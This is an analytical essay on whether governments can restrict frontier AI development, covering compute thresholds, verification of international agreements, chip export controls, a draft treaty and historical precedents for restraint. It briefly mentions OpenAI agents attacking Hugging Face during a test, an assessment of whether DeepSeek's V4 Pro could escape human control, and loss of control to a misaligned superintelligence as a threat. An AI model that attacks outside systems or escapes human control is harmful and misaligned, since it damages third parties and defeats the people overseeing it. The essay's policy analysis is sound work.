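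Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities and needed 3 per cent of the compute. Its makers had full access to the original, but an outsider who pays to use a closed model normally sees only its answers. Even so, distillation helps explain how trailing developers stay close to the leading ones.

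But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI explains that it makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't let a developer reach higher ones with the same compute. If a ban stopped everyone from training above the threshold, there would be no stronger model to copy. If it stopped only some developers, the others could still train one, and its abilities would spread.

Developers can also spread a large training run across several sites, so that no single site has to be big enough to attract attention. Barnett treats this as one of the main threats to a compute threshold. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or using intelligence agencies to look for hidden projects, but this would make enforcement more expensive and intrusive. So far, the leading open-weight models have come from companies such as Moonshot and Amazon, not from volunteers who pool their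 computers.

### The case against licensing in 2023

Soon after the open letter of March 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor argued against restricting AI development. They wrote in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology) that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, and that enforcing it would take "increasingly draconian" surveillance as training got cheaper. Training an image classifier to the same standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the best open models, had needed only 384 chips for two months, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. They concluded that licensing would achieve a delay of a few years at most.

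They also thought licensing would make AI more dangerous by leaving it to a few companies. If thousands of applications used the same model, one security flaw would affect them all. If every employer used the same hiring tool, a person it rejected might not be able to get a job anywhere.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made a similar case that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that limits on compute were impossible to enforce because people all over the world could connect their computers and train a model together, and gamers alone had more computing capacity than the AI industry. He worried most about power, because people inside a few companies would have full access to the most powerful technology in history while everyone else used a restricted version. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead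 of how they develop it.

Their point about falling costs has held up well. Nearly every recent estimate for language models shows costs falling faster than the classifier's, which fell about 1.7-fold a year. But the cost of building the best model has risen. Howard thought about $100 million would be enough to join the leaders, which put it within reach of most governments and thousands of companies. By late 2026, Anthropic was spending roughly that much on compute and infrastructure every day. A government would therefore have fewer frontier developers to watch than he expected, which makes restriction more practical but also makes his worry about concentrated power more serious.

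Howard's distinction between use and development has become harder to defend. He argued that developing a model can't be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but rules for using AI in hospitals or hiring would not have covered this test.

### Resilience instead of restriction

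Narayanan and Kapoor have since become more pessimistic about how much time restriction can gain. They put it at a few months in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2026. Like Koonin, they think AI lacks a physical bottleneck such as the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, paid access to closed ones and eventually the publication of research.

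Some researchers want to focus on preparing society for powerful AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they see making each model safe as only part of the answer. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, also wants resilience to be the main goal of AI policy, and defines it as "the ability to withstand shocks, adapt, and recover".

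The Firefox test illustrates this. If browser makers deliver security fixes as soon as they publish them, attackers have no gap between the two to exploit, whichever model they use. Such measures work against criminals who ignore licensing rules and against models that nobody can recall. They would also be useful if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear.

Resilience is difficult to achieve, though. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for it, and their own account of ignored pandemic advice illustrates this. The OpenAI Foundation has now committed $25 billion in private money to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. But ITPro heard from more than 50 experts, who couldn't agree on what the term means.

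A more basic problem is that a society can recover only from a disaster it survives. Better software and stronger hospitals would help against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, but they would probably do little against a misaligned superintelligence that could find weaknesses faster than people could fix them. Kapoor and his co-authors doubt that AI will transform society that abruptly, because people and organisations change slowly. People who think such an abrupt change is possible will find resilience inadequate on its own.

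Restriction can also support resilience by giving defenders time to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and Narayanan and Kapoor see merit in testing models before release if it gives defenders a head start.

### Stopping everyone or slowing the few

The main reply to the argument from widespread access is that a restriction can be useful without stopping everyone if it slows the few developers who can build the most capable models.

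*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why those developers matter. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to reach a given level of ability. But the developers with the most compute also benefit, and they use the improvement to build more capable models, so they tend to discover new capabilities first. A government that watches them can learn about a dangerous capability before it spreads, even if it can't stop it from spreading eventually.

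The length of the delay depends on who has to obey the rule. If it binds only the leading American companies, their rivals carry on, and the delay is roughly as long as the lag between open-weight models and the leading ones, which is about three to ten months depending on the measurement. It could be a little longer, because followers would no longer have newer American models to learn from. If the rule binds every developer that needs a large cluster, the delay lasts until a small cluster is enough, which takes about four years with the numbers in the worked example.

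The value of slowing frontier development also depends on the kind of danger. It gives limited protection against misuse, because a criminal who wants to break into a company can do a lot of harm with last year's model. Resilience is a better answer to that kind of cybercrime. Slowing the few developers at the frontier is more useful against loss of control, because a superintelligence would have to come from one of them, at least at first.

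Perhaps a dozen organisations could build a model no more than a few months behind the best, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. That is few enough for governments to watch. But American law alone can't bind all of them, and Moonshot's three-month lag suggests that the United States would gain little time by slowing down on its own.

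## Could countries agree on limits and check that they are kept?

To delay AI development by more than a few months, a limit has to bind China as well as the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers, including Barnett, work for MIRI and want a worldwide halt, so both estimates help their case. But six months now looks too long, since Raschka measures the lag at about three.

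### Why sceptics expect no agreement

Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, argued in 2026 that cooperation on AI had become "near impossible". The United States is home to most of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both governments also hope that superintelligence will bring an advantage no rival could match. International bodies can't overrule them, and smaller countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is plainly worse than cooperating.

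The American half of this argument is weaker. A country can regulate its own companies without a treaty, but not its rival's, and countries usually sign arms-control agreements to hold back a rival. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, calls Chinese models "dangerous", so his government would have something to gain from a treaty that limited them, but so far it hasn't been willing to accept limits of its own in return.

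Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, are less certain that agreement is out of reach. They compare three arrangements that countries could make:

- **Non-proliferation.** The countries that have the technology keep it from spreading and agree on how they may use it, as with nuclear weapons.
- **Verified limits.** Countries accept restrictions on developing and using AI, and inspectors check that they comply.
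- **International monopoly.** A single organisation controls the most advanced AI, an idea that many scholars and policymakers favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s.

They also describe a fourth possibility, in which one country gets so far ahead that it can dictate terms to the others.

Only non-proliferation has a strong precedent, and it would leave the United States and China free to build superintelligence. Verified limits would deal with that danger, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also doubt that great powers would accept close inspection. Shells remain just as effective after inspectors count them, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows about it. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but would require countries to give up some sovereignty.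 The researchers concluded in 2024 that it was too soon to tell which of the three approaches was most feasible.

Under Amodei's proposal, democracies could slow down by as much as their lead over China allows, which seems to avoid the problem. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models had trailed American ones in various evaluations for a year while commentators kept saying that China was catching up. If no lead ever feels safe, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. Qian is right that the goal keeps moving, but a three-month lead is short, and officials could reasonably think it leaves little room for a slowdown.

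### What had the two governments agreed by December 2026?

The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but they had not agreed to limit AI training. The table separates their written statements from officials' spoken ones.

| Subject | Source of the commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due by November | Both governments, September | Written |
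| A channel for communicating about AI incidents | Both governments, September | Written |
| Sharing methods for testing advanced models before release | Bessent, November | Spoken |
| Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the Shenzhen talks, November | Written by China |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, November | Spoken |
| Human involvement in any major military action | Bessent, November | Spoken |

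The first two came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what it would have to tell the other. In November, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The exchange would help evaluators in both countries, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to delay a model that failed a test.

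Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's official account of their discussion of AI was one line long, and that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

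Bessent counted the military understanding among the main achievements of the trip. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent also said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. So the one substantive promise concerns how armies use AI and doesn't affect how fast companies develop it.

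A simpler agreement has also been slow. After Xi's visit, China revealed that the two militaries were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents. Negotiators were still working on it in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi still had many chances to talk, and at the start of December they were days away from their fourth meeting of the year.

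China's companies and officials have shown more interest in safety than the summits suggest. An analysis cited by Thorbecke found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. But that autumn Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. In September the Chinese government added loss of control to the risks listed in its safety framework. These steps don't show that China would admit American inspectors, because a company gives up much less when it chooses its own evaluator. They do weaken the claim that China would never slow down for safety. Thorbecke adds that the ruling party's obsession with control gives it its own reasons to fear uncontrolled machines.

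### How could one country check another?

Very few companies make the chips used to train frontier models. TSMC makes most of them, and it prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave a handful of factories and track them to their buyers.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 700 watts, and its share of the servers, networking and cooling roughly doubles that. A cluster of 100,000 would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as about 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show a building and its power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

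Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how inspectors could find out. In their scheme, each country first declares what its large clusters have been doing. Inspectors then have to confirm four things:

1. The declared models and their outputs were produced in the way the country says.
2. Those models have the properties that the agreement requires, such as acceptable results on a safety test.
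3. The known data centres did no other work that would break the rules.
4. The country has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A system of checks is only as reliable as its weakest part. A country that suspected its rival of having a secret data centre, for example, would get little reassurance from knowing everything about the declared ones.

The researchers propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. The table shows how they assessed each layer in July 2025.

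| Layer | How it would work | Did it exist? | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | Some of the features were common, but their use for verification was only proposed | Unsolved technical problems, suppliers that one side distrusts, and old chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Only proposed | Technical and security problems, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
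| Analogue sensors | Instruments such as power meters help estimate the total computing, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Only proposed | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Yes in other fields, and ready to set up for AI | Depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are |
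| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Yes in other fields | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies collect their own evidence | Yes | Uncertain effectiveness, and other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The layers could make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is:

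1 − 0.6³ = 0.78, or 78 per cent.

Over two years, the chance of detecting a violation would be 95 per cent. These numbers are made up, and it is optimistic to assume that the methods work independently, because staff too loyal to report a violation would also not admit to one in an interview. Still, three mediocre methods together can deter a government that has a lot to lose from being caught.

The hardware layers could address China's main objection. Baker and colleagues want the devices to analyse sensitive data confidentially, so that a foreign inspector could learn whether a country had kept the rules without seeing its model weights. If that worked, it would mostly remove Chatham House's reason for thinking that China must refuse. But both countries would have to trust the equipment, and many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.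 The researchers think countries will probably be able to get around the hardware layers until there is substantial progress. They list pilot programmes among the work still to do.

Verification could also leak trade secrets, slow innovation and give whoever runs it a great deal of information and power. Baker and colleagues would limit it to uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months. They leave out small clusters because checking those could mean intruding on ordinary people's computers. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

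If the sceptics are right that only a crisis will produce an agreement, this work becomes more urgent, because governments would then have to use whatever methods were ready. The Cuban Missile Crisis helped push the United States and the Soviet Union into cooperating fairly quickly, and Baker and colleagues think an AI disaster or near miss could do the same.

### What would a treaty say?

MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter than anything governments have discussed. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe, which they say could take decades. The two countries would be the first members of the agreement's executive council, and each could check the other's compliance independently.

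The draft would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of what the largest training runs use. DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, took about four times that limit. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

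To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Any collection of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At the speed used in the earlier calculation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the upper limit. The threshold is therefore cautious, but it would also bring many universities and medium-sized businesses under international monitoring.

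This treaty would also cover much smaller training runs than Baker and colleagues set out to verify. About 950 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month, while their verification layers are meant for thousands of chips running for several months. Existing verification research would therefore suit a treaty on frontier models much better than it suits this one.

Because better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on compute, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

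Countries outside the agreement would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If any country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The paper leaves those means vague, but it compares them to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Using them against a nuclear-armed country would be very dangerous, so among the great powers the treaty would depend mostly on each one wanting it to last.

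Scher and colleagues are frank about the draft's other weaknesses:

- Governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.
- It would give up valuable uses of AI and the American lead.
- Inspections could leak secrets.
- A new way of building AI that needed far less computing could defeat the limits.
- Data centres would remain standing, so a country that left the agreement could resume training quickly.

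They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is convincing only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others would see monitoring as a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against something that may never happen.

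The drafters don't expect governments to sign the draft as it stands, but they think it is worth having ready. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control often has. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 are measures of this kind, but they fall very far short of a ban on training.

### What do export controls show?

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can restrict AI through chips. The United States imposed the first restrictions in October 2022 and extended them a year later to cover sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

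Companies in China then found that they could rent access to chips they weren't allowed to buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. The 2023 rule didn't expressly cover this, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

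BIS wavered on the policy in 2026. In January it began to judge applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May it confirmed that the controls still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to the law firm article *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

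The rule on renting took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and added licence requirements for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing restrictions.

The rule requires a licence when someone knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre already owns, if the centre starts serving such a customer. Exporters are expected to get records of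 how the data centre checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign.

This is a lot of supervision for a government to claim over buildings in other countries, and it applies at nearly the scale of computing that MIRI's draft treaty would limit. But it may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier backed a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had that power. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

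The chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but nobody knows how far behind they would have been without the controls. China has had only about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022, and its models have stayed behind. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", although he also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build up domestic production. Despite the controls, Moonshot got within about three months of the best American models.

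The controls had gaps throughout this period. Besides the rentals, there were reports of smuggling, and restricted Nvidia chips were recently found in a data centre that China Telecom uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. The results show that a government has to know who is using a chip as well as control who buys it. Because of the gaps, they don't show what a tight limit on compute would do. A treaty could work better in one respect, because China would help enforce it, whereas export controls give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that no outsider can inspect.

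### Can a government stop its own companies?

An international limit would also depend on each government's power over companies at home. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order set up a voluntary system for testing models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless describes the result as licensing in practice.

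The withdrawal shows that the American government can take a leading model off the market without a new law. It also counts against Koonin's argument that an AI company could escape supervision by moving abroad, since Anthropic complied. However, the withdrawal was easy to carry out because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch off access. That would have been impossible with an open-weight model.

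The case is much less informative about training. A company that withdraws a model can still use it internally and train the next one. Anthropic had released another model, Claude Fable 5.1, by the beginning of September. Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping a company from training a model in the United States and keeping it there. This matters because some dangers, such as the Hugging Face attack, arise before a model's release.

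In 2023 Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that no US federal or state agency had clear legal authority to halt training. It added that the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information, might also protect a company's right to train a model on lawfully obtained data. The article called this argument good but untested, and predicted that companies would immediately challenge any moratorium in court.

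Its practical objections hold up less well now. Brookings expected the government to rely on companies' own reports, because data and computing power were easy to get and violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. That may be true of small models, but a frontier model now takes billions of dollars and a data centre that anyone can see. It is still hard to decide which systems a ban should cover, and still unclear what happens when a temporary halt expires.

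Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law. The bill that Senator Sanders announced in September would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, also called for a pause and a ban, writing that it "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA. But Trump has vowed to oppose rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". Unless he changed his mind, supporters of a ban would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. The courts would still have to decide the First Amendment question.

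Some campaigners are trying to stop development without Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Using the warnings as evidence gives executives a new reason to keep such fears to themselves. The nonprofits are asking a lot of a judge, who would have to use consumer law to halt an entire line of research over a harm that hasn't happened. A victory would stop five of the world's leading developers, but a Californian court couldn't give orders to Moonshot, which is based in China.

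## Have powerful technologies been held back before?

Stopping AI development would be easier to imagine if governments had already stopped a comparable technology. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that efforts to stop a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago (2025) points out in *Technocalvinism* that Mechanize is recruiting, and that engineers are easier to hire if they think automation will happen with or without them.

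*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and a great deal of medical research. Grace writes that the American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gives a longer list with more unusual examples in a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog. The Soviet Union abandoned an early version of the internet, and the United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

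### Five cases

These lists don't reveal much unless we know how tempting each technology was. The table compares five well-known cases.

| Technology | Reward | Who could build it | Could others see cheating? | Substitute | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Laboratories in many countries | Rarely | Other fertility treatments | About 30 years |
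| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers, larger for others | Dozens of countries | Rarely | Nuclear weapons | Over 50 years on paper, but the Soviet Union cheated for about 20 |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Dozens of countries | Usually | None, except a powerful ally's protection | Over 55 years of slower spread, but no halt |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Billions of dollars a year | Chemical companies in many countries | Yes, by measuring the air | Other chemicals | Nearly 40 years |
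| Civilian nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Most industrial countries | Yes | Coal and gas | About 45 years in the United States, but not in France or China |

Restraint on human cloning has held without a binding worldwide treaty. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Grace finds this notable because she thinks cloning and genetic manipulation would make countries more competitive. But a government would have to wait about 20 years for a clone to grow up, and most people who want a child have easier options. Cloning and gene editing are also hard to detect. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. No inspector had caught him before then, though China later imprisoned him.

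The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the convention has no inspections because the signatories didn't think verification was possible, and they signed anyway because a violation would not have threatened them seriously.

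In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. The University of Michigan School of Information calls this "an impressive feat" and credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By Maas's count, governments pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This took constant effort from the United States and the Soviet Union, which protected countries that complied and threatened those that didn't. But the superpowers limited their own arsenals much less, and together they had more than 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

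The most complete success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals in refrigerators and aerosol cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country joined, partly because members restricted trade with outsiders and paid poorer countries to switch. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. However, the chemicals were a small part of the economy, and companies such as DuPont could sell the replacements.

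The growth of civilian nuclear power in the United States slowed without a ban. In 1973 officials forecast that it would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (Jeffrey Heninger, AI Impacts) reports that no American reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Because companies built fewer plants, they also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Competition from gas contributed to the slowdown too. France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors, so the American slowdown did little to restrain it.

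These cases refute the broadest claim, that people always develop a profitable technology as fast as they can. They are much less useful as evidence about weapons.

### Military technologies without a substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They considered three treaties that might look like exceptions:

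- **The Biological Weapons Convention.** Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and the major powers already had something better. British analysts wrote at the time that biological warfare had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb".
- **The Outer Space Treaty of 1967.** It bans putting nuclear weapons in space, but not developing them. The superpowers had largely lost interest in the idea by then, and could easily see what a rival put into orbit.
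- **The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.** It limited missile defences that would not have changed the strategic balance. The United States withdrew in 2002, once the technology began to look viable.

None of the five cases in the table is a counterexample. Cloning, ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear power are not weapons, and biological weapons had a substitute. The major powers kept building nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. Many smaller countries gave them up, but often because a nuclear-armed ally promised to protect them. Neither the United States nor China has an ally that could offer it similar protection if its rival built superintelligence first.

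The closest thing to a counterexample may be the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Battleships were then the most powerful weapons in the world, and the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap some, stop building new ones for ten years and limit the size of later ones. The countries could check each other's compliance fairly well because a battleship takes years to build in a large shipyard. The limits lasted until 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. But the treaty let the countries keep large fleets of battleships, and they put more effort into cruisers and submarines, which were partial substitutes.

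Scher and colleagues cite a different precedent for their treaty against superintelligence, a 1995 agreement that bans laser weapons designed to blind people. It is a good example of governments acting before a weapon had spread. But armies had many other ways to disable an enemy, so the ban fits the sceptics' rule.

The failed 1946 attempt to control nuclear weapons is a closer parallel. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have handed its nuclear weapons to an international body, but only after a system of control was in place. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the lesson that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Amodei's plan has the same weakness, because it would slow development only as far as the lead over China allows.

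Explaining why such limits fail, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a new technology only opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His main example is Japan, whose rulers brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. By his account, the country then largely went without firearms for about 200 years, though historians dispute how completely it gave them up. The restraint lasted only until a stronger power challenged Japan. An American fleet arrived in 1853 with steamships and modern cannon, and within decades Japan had modernised its army and industry.

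### How strong is the sceptics' rule?

Drago objects that Mechanize's version of the argument is unfalsifiable, because Mechanize can call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it and not decisive if they give it up. This is a good criticism of Mechanize, but it works less well against Emery-Xu and colleagues. They didn't have to infer from the ban that biological weapons were not worth much, because the British analysts dismissed the weapons at the time.

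A more serious problem is that very few technologies have been both militarily powerful and impossible to replace. Suppose governments had seriously tried to restrict such a technology five times and had failed every time. If each attempt had a 45 per cent chance of success, the chance of five failures would be:

0.55⁵ = 0.05, or 5 per cent.

Five failures would therefore be only borderline evidence against a chance of success as high as 45 per cent. These numbers are made up, and the sceptics could reply that major powers have rarely even tried, which is itself a bad sign. Still, the record is much better evidence that holding back a powerful technology is very difficult than that it is impossible.

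The rule also assumes that the technology would help whoever builds it. Grace argues that if a superintelligence would probably destroy its makers, people have no more reason to build it than a useless machine. Biological weapons were partly like this because they could infect the attacker's own side. But she admits that the people in charge may wrongly believe that such an AI would be good for them. Each more capable model also brings real advantages until one is too capable to control, and nobody knows where that point is.

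### Which cases do people remember?

The historical record is biased in two directions. Maas argues that one bias makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones that were never built, some of which left no public record. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even if its developers gave it up because of the risks.

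The opposite bias comes from counting every abandoned project as an act of restraint. A search for examples of restraint will probably turn up some projects that ended for other reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and Maas accepts that some projects on his list ended because they seemed unworkable or redundant. Grace's list includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but she adds that maybe they "just aren't useful".

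AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tries to avoid this second bias by looking for what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group has investigated nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and that infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines could have saved at least 100,000 lives.

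But most of those benefits would have gone to the public, which Korzekwa calls the biggest reason to doubt the cases. Pfizer, for example, might have earned little extra by finishing its vaccine two months earlier. He can't tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI companies can charge customers for much of what they build.

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, found about 40 large-scale bans on technologies in the past 1,000 years. Few lasted long, and more recent bans tended to be shorter. He concluded that "prohibitions are in effect postponements".

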